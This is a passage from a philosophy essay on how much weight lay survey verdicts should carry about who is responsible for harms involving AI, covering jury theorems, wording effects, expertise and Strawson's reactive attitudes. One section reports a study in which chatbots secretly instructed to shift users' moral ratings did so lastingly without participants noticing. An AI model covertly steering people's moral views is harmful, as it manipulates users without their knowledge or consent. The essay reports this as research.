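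Björnsson lists five conditions that determine how strong the crowd argument is. No answer should be much more likely than the others beforehand, and the question should have one correct answer, whoever is answering it. People's chances of being right should be independent, and they should do better than chance on this particular question. Finally, a large enough majority should favour one side. His test case is determinism, where the share of respondents who attribute responsibility ranges from 14% to 89% depending on the wording. Surveys about AI raise some different difficulties.

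Many of these studies report average ratings, not majorities, and an average can be above the midpoint even when most people's ratings are below it. If six people rate the hospital's responsibility at 3 out of 7 and four rate it at 7, the average is 4.6, which is above the midpoint of 4. We also can't simply count every rating above the midpoint as a "yes", because nobody has settled which rating amounts to one.

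Comparisons between versions of a story are even less like a vote. Kneer and Christen found that participants rated a general more responsible for sending an AI pilot than for sending a human one. But each participant read only one version, so none of them judged whether commanders are more responsible when they use AI. Researchers could fix both problems by asking a yes-or-no question about each party and publishing the counts. They would need a separate question for each party because several parties can be responsible for the same death, and Condorcet's argument in this form covers only questions with two answers.

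Respondents are also probably not all answering the same question. Lima and colleagues found that the gap between how people judged humans and AI programs depended on which of eight notions of responsibility they were asked about. If some respondents take "responsible" to mean blameworthy and others take it to mean liable to pay, adding up their answers tells us little about either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes this kind of ambiguity as often a more serious problem in political decisions than the worry that no correct answer exists. The theorem can still apply once the question is unambiguous.

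Ernest Sosa raised a similar objection to a survey on determinism, suggesting that its respondents were using two senses of "responsible". Weigel (2009), in *Experimental Philosophy Is Here to Stay*, replies that merely verbal disputes are easy to dissolve, and this one isn't. If she steals your pen and you blame her, it won't help her to say that you and she mean different things by "responsible". She may be right about the pen, but in the triage case, someone who says the hospital is responsible and someone who says it isn't might well stop arguing once they learn that the first was talking about compensation and the second about blame. Björnsson has a better test, checking whether the same people's answers about responsibility and deserved blame correlate, and in the determinism studies they mostly do.

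It is harder to establish that respondents do better than chance, because we could only get independent proof of their reliability by already knowing who is responsible. Björnsson thinks we don't need such proof before counting their answers. If people have the abilities that a question calls for, we may presume that they get it right more often than not, until we find a specific reason to think otherwise. One such reason would be a mistake that pushes many people towards the same answer, unlike random mistakes, which cancel out.

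Researchers can sometimes find such a mistake and set aside the answers it affects. Björnsson describes a study by Nadelhoffer and colleagues, who told participants about people living in a deterministic universe and then asked how likely these people were to do something other than what the past and the laws of nature determined. The right answer is 0%, but well over half the participants gave a higher figure. Of that group, 63% agreed that the people in the story were fully morally responsible, compared with 46% of those who answered 0%. Researchers who survey people about AI could likewise ask what respondents think the triage tool knew and whether the nurse could see its reasons, then compare those who understood the story with those who didn't. Whether mistaken beliefs about AI are common enough to overturn the presumption of reliability is a further question.

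This presumption matters a great deal because the formula is symmetrical around one half. If each of Björnsson's 1,000 judges is right with probability .495 instead of .505, the same 605 votes give the majority view a probability of about .985 of being wrong. Nobody could measure people's reliability on a disputed moral question precisely enough to tell .495 from .505.

The vote count in the example would also practically never occur by chance. If 1,000 independent judges were each right with probability .505, about 505 of them would be right, with a standard deviation of about 16. A count of 605 is more than six standard deviations away. Anyone who saw 605 votes should conclude that the judges are more reliable than .505, or much less reliable, or not independent. Björnsson makes a related point that if 57% of a large group agrees and each member tracks the truth independently, their average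 reliability is unlikely to be much above .57. Romeijn and Atkinson, in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, don't assume that the jurors' reliability is known, and instead update their estimate of it in light of the vote. They find that the number of jurors then matters as well as the lead.

A lopsided vote suggests that something is leading people to the same answer. It might be the truth or a shared bias, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

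The prior odds of responsibility depend on whom the survey asks about. List shows that Condorcet's formula leaves prior odds out, and that they can matter a great deal. With judges of reliability .55 and even prior odds, a lead of 23 votes is enough to give the verdict a probability of .99. If the verdict's prior probability is only .01, it takes a lead of 46. Before reading any survey, we might well think it about as likely as not that the hospital is blameworthy. But someone who accepts Sparrow's argument that only a being that can suffer could be responsible will think it very unlikely that a triage tool is responsible. If she starts at .01, then 61 votes out of 100 for the tool's guilt should raise her probability a great deal, but only to slightly below even odds.

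### What shared sources do to a crowd

Björnsson worries most about the independence condition. The usual threat to it is that people copy each other. In his extreme case, one judge forms an opinion from inconclusive evidence and everyone else tries to repeat it. Their agreement is then no more reliable than that one judge's evidence, however many of them there are.

People who take surveys online mostly don't know each other and can't see each other's answers, so they are unlikely to copy. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the judgments of people who never meet can still be dependent if the same things influence them. Everyone in one condition of a vignette experiment reads the same few sentences. Many have also seen the same films about robots and the same news about self-driving cars, and have learned from similar experiences which excuses to accept. If the vignette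 misleads one of them, it will probably mislead others too.

An invented survey shows how much this can matter. Suppose 195 of 300 people hold the hospital responsible and each has a probability of .52 of being right. If they are independent, the lead of 90 gives odds of more than 1,300 to 1, so the hospital is almost certainly responsible. Now suppose shared sources produce a correlation of 0.1 between any two people's answers, even once we take the true answer as given. Statisticians who work with correlated samples often calculate an effective sample size, the number of independent people who would be equally informative:

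300 / (1 + 299 × 0.1) ≈ 9.7

The 300 respondents now count for about 10. If 65% of those 10 agree, they lead by about 3, and the probability that the hospital is responsible falls to about .56.

This correction is only a rough approximation. Statisticians use it to work out how precise an average is, and correlated judges don't behave exactly like a smaller number of independent ones. The figure of 0.1 is a guess, and a researcher couldn't estimate it from one survey with one question, because all the respondents would have been exposed to the shared influences and there would be nothing to compare them with. Still, the calculation shows that a weak correlation can remove nearly all the evidential value of a large majority. Recruiting more people hardly helps, because with a correlation of 0.1 the effective number can never exceed 10, even if a million people answer. If they all agreed, the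 probability would still be only about .69.

If we take as given the influences people share, such as the exact story and the news coverage, their remaining errors may well be independent. But the theorem then also requires people to be reliable given those influences, and sometimes they won't be, because the story is misleading. Including more influences therefore makes independence more plausible but makes it less plausible that people always beat chance. Dietrich (2008) argues that no notion of probability justifies both assumptions at once. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, also reject Condorcet's result that a large enough jury becomes practically certain to be right.

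The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a more realistic version of the theorem, in which people only need to be reliable more often than they are unreliable. Larger groups still do at least as well as smaller ones, but the evidence they share limits their accuracy. If that evidence points to the right answer 60% of the time and the wrong one 40% of the time, even an enormous crowd will be right about 60% of the time.

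This suggests that survey researchers would learn more from varied stories than from larger samples. A hundred people who each read a different account of an AI-related death would share fewer influences on their judgments than a thousand who read the same one. Kneer and Christen's similar results in the US, Japan and Germany help a little, because they make it less likely that one country's culture produced the pattern. But participants in all three countries read the same story about a pilot bombing soldiers.

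Björnsson concludes that a large crowd of non-specialists may add little to the judgement of specialists, who share most of the crowd's evidence and have some of their own. Like Björnsson, I would not give too much weight to this comparison.

Philosophers also read the same books and learn from the same examples. Surveys of the profession find more compatibilists than incompatibilists, and if philosophers judged independently, this would make compatibilism almost certainly true. Few incompatibilists would accept that, and they can reasonably reply that philosophers don't judge independently. But a philosopher who gives this reply can't then cite agreement among philosophers as if they did. Björnsson thinks surveys of lay people can at least check groupthink by showing whether philosophers have ignored an important part of how other people think about responsibility.

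### What competence with the concept supports

Ordinary people also know what "responsible" means, because they use the word and other people understand them. That is a reason to listen to them regardless of how many agree. Weigel argues that the free will debate is about the ordinary concept of responsibility, since philosophers want to know whether everyday praise, blame and punishment are justified. A philosopher who proved that nobody is responsible in some technical sense would not have answered that question. Alfred Mele, whom Nahmias and colleagues quote, warns that an analysis that departs from the ordinary concept may have "nothing more than a philosophical fiction as its subject matter".

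Björnsson discusses a view on which competence with the concept of responsibility gives people access to some truths about responsibility. They can consider an imagined case and see whether the concept applies, much as someone who has the concept of a promise can see that a person who was only joking hasn't made one. Philosophical arguments can help them see more clearly but aren't strictly necessary.

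Other philosophers deny that having a concept tells us much about the nature of what it refers to. People used the word "water" competently for centuries without knowing that water is H₂O. Björnsson thinks ordinary judgements may still have some authority. He draws on an account by Laura and François Schroeter, which says that people with different ideas of responsibility can be talking about the same thing because they all take themselves to be continuing one shared tradition of using the word. On this account, the word refers to whatever makes best sense of that tradition as a whole. Ordinary people belong to the tradition, so they have access to the practices that an interpretation has to make sense of, and it would be odd to assume from the start that their judgements are no better than chance.

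Lay agreement about AI supports conclusions about what responsibility requires. Stuart and Kneer's participants blamed a robot much more when told that it knew its fertiliser was polluting the groundwater than when told that it didn't. This is some evidence that blame, as people ordinarily understand it, depends on knowledge even when the agent is a machine. These answers would count against a philosopher who claimed that an agent's knowledge has no bearing on blame.

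But the study can't show whether any real machine knows such a thing, because participants learned from the story that the robot did. Björnsson makes a similar distinction about free will. People may be able to work out from their grasp of the concepts whether responsibility is compatible with determinism, but whether human decisions are determined is an empirical question, and non-specialists have no independent access to the answer. Similarly, a respondent may understand that the nurse is blameworthy only if she could have noticed the tool's mistake, but to know whether she could have, he would need to know what the tool showed her, how often it was wrong and how long she had with each patient.

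Surveys that name real products mix questions about concepts with questions about facts. When the Americans in Ladak and colleagues' survey rated a Tesla's moral agency well above a Roomba's, they were relying on their idea of what moral agency requires and on their beliefs about what the car can do. Competence with the concept gives us a reason to trust their idea of moral agency, but not their beliefs about the car.

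Even a respondent who knows all the facts might find that the concept of responsibility gives no clear answer. People learned to use "responsible" by talking about each other, and they nearly always have feelings, a reputation and something to lose. A machine might make decisions without any of these. People have rarely had to decide which of them matters for responsibility, so the shared concept may not yet determine whether such a machine could be responsible. If it doesn't, the majority's answer can't be correct, because the question has no correct answer.

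## The case that lay verdicts should count for little

Many philosophers doubt that surveys can help answer questions about responsibility, even when those questions have correct answers. Their oldest reason goes back to David Hume, who pointed out that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises that only describe what is. If a survey finds that 70 per cent of respondents blame a nurse, it doesn't follow that she deserves blame, because that is a claim about how people ought to treat her.

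The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this up to a point, but replies that nobody proposes to deduce morality from a poll. The dispute is about evidence, and evidence rarely entails what it supports. If a radiologist thinks a scan shows a tumour, it doesn't follow that there is one, but her patient would be foolish to ignore her. Her opinion is evidence because radiologists are more likely to report a tumour when there is one. Survey answers are evidence about the nurse only if people are more likely to blame her when she deserves it. No survey can establish that alone, so anyone who cites one as evidence relies on at least one moral assumption from outside it.

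Some philosophers object instead that fundamental moral principles, if true at all, are necessarily true, whereas a survey can only show what people happen to think. One reply, given in the encyclopedia, is that moral principles have to suit creatures like us, and experiments help to establish what we are like. If nobody can stay alert through a whole shift of approving correct ratings, a principle that blames the nurse for a single lapse is too demanding. This reply is a good defence of experiments on attention but gives little support to opinion polls. A better defence of polls is that contingent facts can be evidence for necessary truths. For example, what a calculator displays is a contingent fact about a machine, and people rightly rely on it for arithmetic.

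The more serious arguments against lay verdicts are therefore about whether people's answers depend, even loosely, on who deserves blame.

### First reactions and considered judgements

Kauppinen (2007), in *The Rise and Fall of Experimental Philosophy*, argues that surveys record the wrong judgements. On his account, a philosopher who writes that "we would say" someone is blameless is claiming that people would say so if they were competent with the concept, considered the case carefully and without distraction, and were influenced only by what the words mean. She isn't predicting what passers-by would tell a researcher. Kauppinen uses "robust intuitions" for judgements that meet these conditions and "surface intuitions" for the answers that surveys collect.

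The condition about meaning is the least obvious. In an experiment by Joshua Knobe that Kauppinen discusses, a company chairman approves a profitable programme and says he doesn't care at all about its effect on the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% of respondents said he had harmed it intentionally, but when it helped, 77% said he had not helped it intentionally. Knobe concluded that moral considerations are part of people's concept of intentional action. But Adams and Steadman suggested that people say "intentionally" in the first case because denying it would sound like excusing the chairman. Similarly, a respondent who thinks the triage nurse blameless might give her a 3 out of 7 because a 1 would seem to dismiss the man's death.

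Kauppinen thinks surveys can't check whether respondents meet his conditions. To identify competent respondents, a researcher must already know which uses of the concept are correct. Counting answers can't establish this, because a whole community can misapply its own concepts. To find out whether respondents have made a mistake by their own standards, the researcher would need to talk with them, asking for their reasons and confronting them with similar cases.

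He also poses a dilemma for anyone who cites majorities. Shaun Nichols asked students about a psychopathic criminal who says he knows that hurting people is wrong but doesn't care. Nearly 85% said the man really understands that it is wrong. If each answer reflects the respondent's own concept, the other 15% have a different concept, and the two groups don't actually disagree. If they do disagree, they share a concept and one group is misapplying it, but the percentages don't show which one.

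The dilemma shows that a majority can't settle what a shared concept implies, but the majority's view may still be evidence about it. The crowd argument already assumes that people share a concept and apply it imperfectly.

Kauppinen's own remedy suggests the best reply about the conditions. He recommends dialogue, in which a philosopher varies the examples, draws out implications and offers alternative readings of the question. He regards this as a return to Socrates and a departure from experiment, but researchers can hold such conversations with a few hundred people and record their final views. Participants could rate the nurse, explain their rating, hear from someone who disagrees and then rate her again. Kauppinen argues that first reactions can differ from considered judgements, and comparing the two ratings would show how often they do and by how much. If few people changed their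 minds, a quick survey would be a decent substitute for this longer procedure.

Until someone does this for AI cases, Kauppinen's argument is a good reason to treat the existing ratings as weak evidence. It would justify ignoring them only if first reactions were unrelated to what people think after reflection, which would be surprising.

### Answers that change with the wording

Another worry is that people's answers depend on features of the question that have nothing to do with responsibility. The best evidence comes from studies on determinism. In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, Nichols and Knobe (2007) told students at the University of Utah about Universe A, where earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including people's decisions. Some students then read that Bill, who lives in Universe A, burns down his house to kill his wife and three children so that he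 can be with his secretary, and 72% of them said he was fully morally responsible. Other students were asked only whether a person in Universe A can be fully morally responsible, and 14% said yes.

If Bill is responsible, it must be possible for someone in Universe A to be responsible, so the two majorities can't both be right. Nichols and Knobe also tried a one-sentence version in which Bill stabs his family, and 50% gave the answer that fits compatibilism. The detail of the longer story may therefore account for some of the difference, though the shorter version also asked whether it was *possible* that Bill was responsible. Björnsson collects several such comparisons:

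| What differed between the versions | Share attributing responsibility |
|---|---|
| A particular murderer, or people in general | 72% or 14% |
| Causes described as thoughts and desires, or as brain processes | 87% or 41% |
| Our own world is deterministic, or an imagined one is | 89% or 72% |
| The same causes always have the same effects, or each decision "has to happen" | 52% or 27% |

The second row should worry anyone who surveys people about AI. A researcher can write that the triage tool "decided the man could wait" or that it "computed a score below the threshold", and both may be fair descriptions of the same event. If people rate the tool or the nurse differently depending on which wording she chooses, her results partly reflect that choice.

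Nichols and Knobe suspect that emotion explains the difference between their versions. They describe an experiment by Smart and Loewenstein in which players who had cooperated in a game could penalise one who had cheated. Some set the penalty just before drawing the cheat's number from an envelope, and others just after. Nobody knew whose number it was, yet those who had already drawn it felt angrier and punished more harshly. But Björnsson cites a meta-analysis by Feltz and Cova that seems to conflict with explanations of the determinism results based on emotion, so the cause remains uncertain.

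The psychologist Mark Alicke has long argued that people look for ways to blame someone they dislike. In his best-known experiment, a driver speeding home has an accident that other factors also helped cause. Participants were more likely to name him as its main cause if he was hurrying to hide cocaine from his parents than if he was hurrying to hide their anniversary present. His motive may affect what we should think of him, but it has no bearing on what caused the crash.

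According to the encyclopedia, Kneer and Machery found that people overestimate how likely an accident was once they learn that it occurred, and so judge the person involved more negligent. This is a serious problem for surveys about AI, which usually describe a harm before asking about blame. Respondents who know that the man with back pain died may overestimate how obvious the danger was to the nurse.

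Findings like these can support a debunking explanation, which traces a judgement to a cause that has nothing to do with its truth. Kraaijeveld (2020) applies this strategy to the desire to punish someone when a robot causes harm and no human is clearly to blame. He classes this desire with other moral intuitions that critics trace to automatic emotional reactions, and concludes that it can't justify punishing anyone. His target is the retribution gap that Danaher predicts. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, doubts that he addresses Danaher's worry, which is that the public will lose trust in the law if it can't satisfy their desire for punishment. People may lose that trust even if the desire is unjustified.

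To debunk a verdict, a critic must also show that the emotion behind it would have been much the same if the person had not been blameworthy. Showing that an emotion was involved isn't enough, because anger at a man who burns his family to death may be a response to exactly what makes him blameworthy. Small and Loewenstein come close to meeting this standard, since drawing a number can't make a cheat more blameworthy. Nichols and Knobe don't meet it, because a story about a murder also gives respondents more to judge than an abstract question does.

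Some differences in wording may also change the right answer. Björnsson discusses Roskies and Nichols's suggestion that what responsibility requires could depend on what the actual world is like. If so, people can consistently give one answer about our world and another about an imagined one. But it is much harder to defend giving different answers because a description mentions brains instead of thoughts.

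Wording effects discredit some surveys more than others. When rewording a question changes a result from 87% to 41%, people's answers to that question are poor evidence. We should have more confidence in a judgement that holds up when the story, scale or country changes, as the judgement that humans remain responsible when they use AI mostly has. The list of known distortions has also shrunk. According to the encyclopedia, many experiments in which a smelly or dirty room seemed to make people judge more harshly have failed to replicate. By contrast, about seven in ten findings in experimental philosophy held up in a large replication project.

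### Answers that rest on a factual mistake

Researchers can sometimes tell that a respondent has the facts wrong, and the determinism studies are again an example. In the study whose data Björnsson reanalysed, people who thought that a person in a deterministic story might still act differently were more likely to hold him responsible. Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues describe that study in *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics* (2020), and its details show how hard such mistakes are to detect.

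One study reused the story in which a supercomputer predicts that Jeremy will rob a bank, along with one about a universe that begins again and again and always unfolds in the same way. In the study, 93% of participants passed a comprehension check on whether the scenario was as the story had described it. Yet among those who passed, 50% of those who read about a particular individual and 64% of those who read an abstract version still said there was some chance that the individual would do something different. These participants could repeat the premise but didn't reason from it. Participants made this mistake less often when the story was about a robot, which suggests that they were relying on a belief about human beings in particular.

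The measure is a little crude. The scale ran from "very unlikely" to "very likely", so someone who chose 3 out of 100 may have meant there was practically no chance. But Nadelhoffer and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked whether there was "at least a slight chance" that Jeremy would not rob the bank.

It is less clear that the mistake leads people to hold Jeremy responsible. Nadelhoffer and colleagues found that their data better fit the reverse explanation, that people first judge that Jeremy acts freely and then infer that he might have done otherwise. Either way, people who make the mistake aren't judging a deterministic case, so their answers can't support compatibilism. But correcting their mistake might not change their verdict, and by Björnsson's calculation, 46% of those who didn't make it still attributed full responsibility.

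Another proposed mistake turned out not to be one. Murray and Nahmias noticed that people who thought nobody could be responsible in a deterministic world also tended to agree that people's beliefs and desires there have no effect on what they do. These respondents seemed to believe that determinism bypasses the mind. It doesn't have to, since earlier events could cause an action by causing the desire that leads to it. Björnsson also asked whether earlier events affect actions through people's beliefs and desires, and most of those who denied responsibility agreed that they do. He thinks they had read "no effect" as "no *independent* effect", which is arguably true.

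Suppose a respondent blames the triage tool because she thinks it meant to save the hospital money by turning patients away. If it had no such aim, her verdict should not count as evidence about the tool's guilt. Researchers would need to measure several things to discount such verdicts in a principled way.

Researchers would need to know what a respondent believes about the tool, and a question that only repeats the story won't reveal that. If the tool receives only the form the nurse fills in when the man arrives, they could ask whether it might have noticed him getting worse in the waiting room. Anyone who says yes has misunderstood how it works. Researchers would also have to check what respondents mean. Someone who agrees that the tool "decided" to make the man wait may mean only that its rating led to his wait.

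The belief also has to be clearly false. What information the tool receives is a fact about the software, but philosophers disagree about whether any AI system has intentions, partly because they disagree about what an intention is. A researcher who marks every mention of an AI's intentions as a mistake takes a side in that dispute, and here Kauppinen's complaint about control questions is justified. In many experiments, participants would be mistaken to deny that the machine has a mind. Stuart and Kneer told participants that a robot knew about the pollution it was causing, so a participant who refused to believe this was no longer judging their case.

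Researchers would then have to show that the verdict depends on the belief. Joo found that people who saw more of a mind in an AI also gave it more of the responsibility, but they may have decided to blame it first and then attributed a mind to it to fit that judgment. Researchers could test this by giving a random half of the participants an accurate account of how the tool works and seeing whether they blame it less. They should look just as hard for mistakes that favour the tool or count against the humans. Respondents who think the nurse could see the tool's reasons, for example, will probably blame her too much, and correcting only the mistakes about machines would bias the result.

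### Moral judgements after talking to a chatbot

People increasingly discuss moral questions with AI systems, and these conversations may distort survey answers in a new way. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, including a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change the rating, and four with a chatbot that talked about things unrelated to morality. The first chatbot argued for leniency if the participant's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

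Participants' ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and two weeks later it was 6.8 among the 47 people who returned. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, although only 26 people were in that comparison. Ratings did not change reliably for acts discussed with the neutral chatbot. Ratings of how severely to punish the wrongdoer changed much less consistently.

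The chatbot always pushed participants towards the middle of the scale. People who give an extreme rating once tend to give a less extreme one the next time, so chance could produce a similar pattern. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule this out. They also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because participants rated the two chatbots equally likeable and equally convincing. These ratings are indirect evidence at best, since a person can notice that someone is trying to persuade her and still find him no more convincing than anyone else.

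Changing one's mind in conversation is often good, and Kauppinen's remedy for hasty answers depends on it. But here the participant's first ratings determined which side the chatbot argued for, regardless of the merits. The same person became stricter about one act and more lenient about another because of where those ratings fell. Researchers who use dialogue to obtain considered judgements therefore can't assume that a judgement is considered just because someone reached it by talking. They would need to vary which side the questioner takes and check that people still reach roughly the same judgement.

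The chatbot in the experiment was instructed to persuade, so the result doesn't show that ordinary chatbots push their users in any consistent direction. None of the acts in the experiment was a harm caused by AI, either. But if popular chatbots do lean one way on who is to blame for such harms, a survey of their users will partly measure that leaning. Thousands of respondents who have talked to the same few systems would share a source, so their agreement would be much weaker evidence than their number suggests. The companies that make the chatbots are also among the parties people might blame. At a minimum, researchers should ask respondents whether they have discussed such cases with a chatbot, and which one. Comparing users with non-users won't show whether chatbots changed their verdicts, because the two groups probably differ in other ways, but an experiment like Teng and colleagues'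 that used the triage case could.

### Whether philosophers judge better

If lay judgements are this fragile, we might prefer to rely on philosophers. Kauppinen thinks philosophers can usually work out from the armchair what competent speakers would say, because they have spent years using the concepts and having other people correct them. Nurses and bus drivers have that experience too, but he can claim that philosophers in particular make implicit rules explicit and correct one another over decades.

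Kauppinen illustrates this with the debate over whether someone can sincerely judge that an act is wrong without being at all motivated to avoid it. In 1944, Henry Aiken objected that things we gladly acknowledge to be good can still fail to move us, especially when we are weary. R. M. Hare replied in 1952 that if someone fails to do a thing but feels guilty about it, we normally say that he thinks he ought to have done it. Aiken's cases had left open whether the person felt guilty, and that detail affected what people would say about them. Kauppinen thinks philosophers on both sides have since come to agree about many of the cases, though not about the theory.

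This argument supports long public discussion, but it doesn't show that an individual philosopher's reaction to a new case is better than a nurse's. The encyclopedia cites two papers by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman as evidence that irrelevant factors affect moral intuitions. In the first (2012), they gave professional philosophers and other people pairs of moral cases in different orders. The order affected the philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's, and it also affected which general principles the philosophers later endorsed. In the second (2015), they made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other ways of describing the case. This did not reduce the effects, and philosophers who claimed expertise on the issue were no less susceptible.

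Defenders of expertise can fairly reply that these philosophers were filling in a questionnaire, and that their skill lies in constructing and criticising arguments. Kauppinen defends ordinary people in the same way, since he doesn't accept their quick answers as their real view. A critic who discounts lay answers because they change with the wording has to discount philosophers' quick answers for the same reason. The 2015 result also counts against the idea that pausing to think is enough to turn a first reaction into a considered judgement.

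Training probably helps more with the other kind of mistake. Björnsson reports that students often confuse determinism with fatalism, the view that certain things will happen whatever anyone wants or does. They also confuse whether a wrongdoer *deserves* blame with whether there might be reasons to blame him anyway. Philosophers are much less likely to make these mistakes. But many of the facts that matter in AI cases concern software and hospital routine, and an engineer or an experienced nurse may well judge those facts better than either a philosopher or a survey respondent.

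### If nobody deserves blame

Some philosophers would reject expert and lay verdicts alike, because they think nobody ever deserves blame. They usually deny what Derk Pereboom calls basic desert. A person deserves blame in this sense just because she did something wrong and understood that it was wrong, whether or not blaming her does any good. If nobody deserves blame in this sense, then asking whether the nurse or the programmer deserves more of it rests on a false assumption. Greater agreement among experts would then give us no reason to believe their verdicts, just as we have no reason to believe experienced astrologers even if they agree with each other more than beginners do.

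Gogoshin brings this scepticism to the debate about AI. She assumes that AI systems can't deserve blame and that responsibility gaps therefore exist. But she denies that AI has made matters significantly worse, because she thinks the practice of blaming people was already fundamentally flawed. She cites research on the harm that blame does and criticises other writers on responsibility gaps for assuming that blame is beneficial. If she is right, survey respondents who look for someone to blame after an accident involving AI are extending a bad practice to a new case, and their agreement is no evidence that anyone deserves blame.

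The obvious reply is that blame is useful. Gogoshin sets out several versions of this defence. Daniel Dennett argues that the threat of punishment keeps imperfect people on track, and others argue that blame teaches people to notice moral reasons or lets victims protest against how someone has treated them. But these defences support the practice of blaming people, and that practice can be useful even if the verdicts people reach are false. They would give a hospital a reason to hold its nurses to account when something goes wrong, without showing that any particular nurse deserves to suffer for it.

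A stronger reply is that the sceptic's conclusion is limited in scope. As Gogoshin acknowledges, philosophers widely accept that forward-looking responsibility and at least one version of answerability survive even if basic desert does not. The hospital can still owe the family an explanation, and the manufacturer can still have a duty to repair the tool. Respondents' views on those questions would keep whatever weight they had. This matters for the surveys because Lima and colleagues' participants were more interested in getting a justification from decision-makers than in blaming them.

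Many sceptics also rely on intuitions. Pereboom and others argue that people aren't responsible for their actions if factors beyond their control ultimately produce them, and their case rests partly on readers agreeing when they consider certain examples. A sceptic who argues this way can't also hold that intuitions about responsibility are worthless. Gogoshin avoids this problem because she relies on what blame does to people and doesn't commit herself to the sceptics' theory. But her argument gives reasons to stop blaming people without showing that they never deserve blame.

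## Views on which theory must answer to ordinary practice

Sceptics about desert treat blame as a response to a fact about the wrongdoer, and argue that there is never such a fact. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), P. F. Strawson started from the response itself. He observed how much it matters to people whether someone hurt them on purpose, out of indifference or by accident. We expect some goodwill from each other and feel resentment when we don't get it. Strawson called responses such as resentment, gratitude and hurt feelings "reactive attitudes". He thought we could understand responsibility by looking at when people have these attitudes and when they give them up.

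Sometimes people give up resentment because of an excuse. If a nurse spills a patient's medicine because a colleague bumped into her, she showed the patient no ill will, though he could still resent her on another occasion. In other cases, the person is exempt. Open University teaching material on Strawson's essay gives the examples of a child and an addict, whom we don't regard as fully responsible because of who or how they are. We can take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards such people, trying to manage, train or treat them instead of resenting them. Everyone takes this attitude to a faulty thermometer, but the surveys are less clear on whether people take it to a triage tool.

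Strawson used this distinction against the sceptic. Determinism doesn't imply that somebody is always bumping into us or that we are all like small children, so it is neither an excuse nor an exemption. He concluded that no general thesis of this kind could give us a reason to abandon the reactive attitudes altogether. According to *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, some readers take him to mean that people are psychologically incapable of abandoning them. Others take him to mean that nobody can criticise a whole practice using notions that the practice itself constitutes. Strawson later wrote, in a passage McKenna and Russell quote, that our natural disposition to these attitudes is secure against arguments that they are unjustified. The psychological claim alone wouldn't worry a sceptic much, because people who can't stop blaming each other may still be wrong to do it.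 McGeer (2014) also finds an openly consequentialist defence in the essay, which appeals to the effects of holding people responsible.

### Which comes first

In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon argue that disputes about AI and blame repeat an older disagreement about the order of explanation. On a response-independent view, facts about a person, such as what she knew and controlled, make her responsible and so make it appropriate to hold her responsible. On a response-dependent view, the practice of holding people responsible determines who is responsible. Many philosophers credit Strawson with the response-dependent view, but Oimann and Tollon note that he never used the phrase "holding responsible" and never explicitly claimed that the practice comes first in the explanation.

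On the response-dependent view, being responsible is more like being funny than like being poisonous. A joke isn't funny if it could never amuse anyone, but a berry can be poisonous even if everybody eats it without hesitation.

A survey answer means something different on each view. If responsibility resembles poison, a respondent who blames the hospital is reporting on something independent of her answer, and may do so well or badly. If it resembles humour, her answer is a sample of the practice that makes the hospital responsible. A researcher who takes the response-dependent view therefore has less reason to ask whether respondents do better than chance, and more reason to ask whether they represent the people whose practice it is. A sample of young online volunteers would be a serious flaw. The researcher should also ask how closely the answers resemble the practice, since respondents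 only move a slider, while people who resent someone in real life listen to his excuses, accept his apology and sometimes forgive him.

A crude version of the response-dependent view has absurd results. Kneer and Christen's participants rated the AI pilot's responsibility above the midpoint in Germany but not reliably so in Japan, and it would be odd if the same machine were responsible for the same bombing in one country but not the other. In an example from Oimann and Tollon, most people in a society begin to hold young children morally responsible, but this would not make the children responsible.

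Defenders of the view usually reply that a reaction counts only if it is fitting, meaning that there is the right sort of reason to feel it. Someone who mistakes a piece of wood in the water for a snake is understandably afraid, but his fear doesn't fit the wood. A grieving family's anger at a triage tool may likewise be understandable without fitting the tool. On this reply, responsibility doesn't depend on how many people happen to be angry, but defenders then have to explain what makes anger fitting. If they say that anger fits only those who can control what they do and understand why it matters, they will agree with the response-independent theorist about nearly every case and disagree only about whether control matters because our practice makes it matter.

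Oimann and Tollon classify writers on responsibility gaps by their vocabulary. Sparrow and Heather Roff, who reaches a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons, ground responsibility in autonomy, control and knowledge, so Oimann and Tollon count them as response-independent theorists. They also put Himmelreich, Danaher and Kraaijeveld in this group, but as doubting that there is a gap. They class Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh, who describe responsibility as a changing relation between people, as response-dependent theorists who deny the gap. On this account, Sparrow and Tigard make little progress against each other because they disagree about what would have to be missing for a gap to exist.

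The diagnosis is helpful, but some of the labels are doubtful. For example, Danaher's prediction of a retribution gap seems to presuppose a responsibility gap rather than question one.

Oimann and Tollon found nobody who holds a response-dependent view and also believes in responsibility gaps, and they consider the combination highly improbable. But Strawson's distinctions show how a response-dependent view could allow a gap. Suppose people who know all the facts excuse the nurse, the managers and the programmers, and take the objective attitude to the tool. The practice would then leave nobody to blame for the man's death. Researchers could test whether people do this by giving respondents the full facts and letting them excuse or exempt each party in turn.

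According to Oimann and Tollon, evidence that people blame robots is a problem for every camp. Sparrow must either explain why these reactions don't count or change his conditions for responsibility. Himmelreich must argue that people are wrong to blame the machine and should blame only the humans. The problem is greatest for Tigard, who would have to take the idea of blaming robots seriously if our reactions partly constitute responsibility. The surveys don't yet challenge him much, though, because their middling averages don't show a settled practice of holding machines responsible. If one developed, he would have to accept it or explain why the reactions don't fit.

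### Following practice or correcting it

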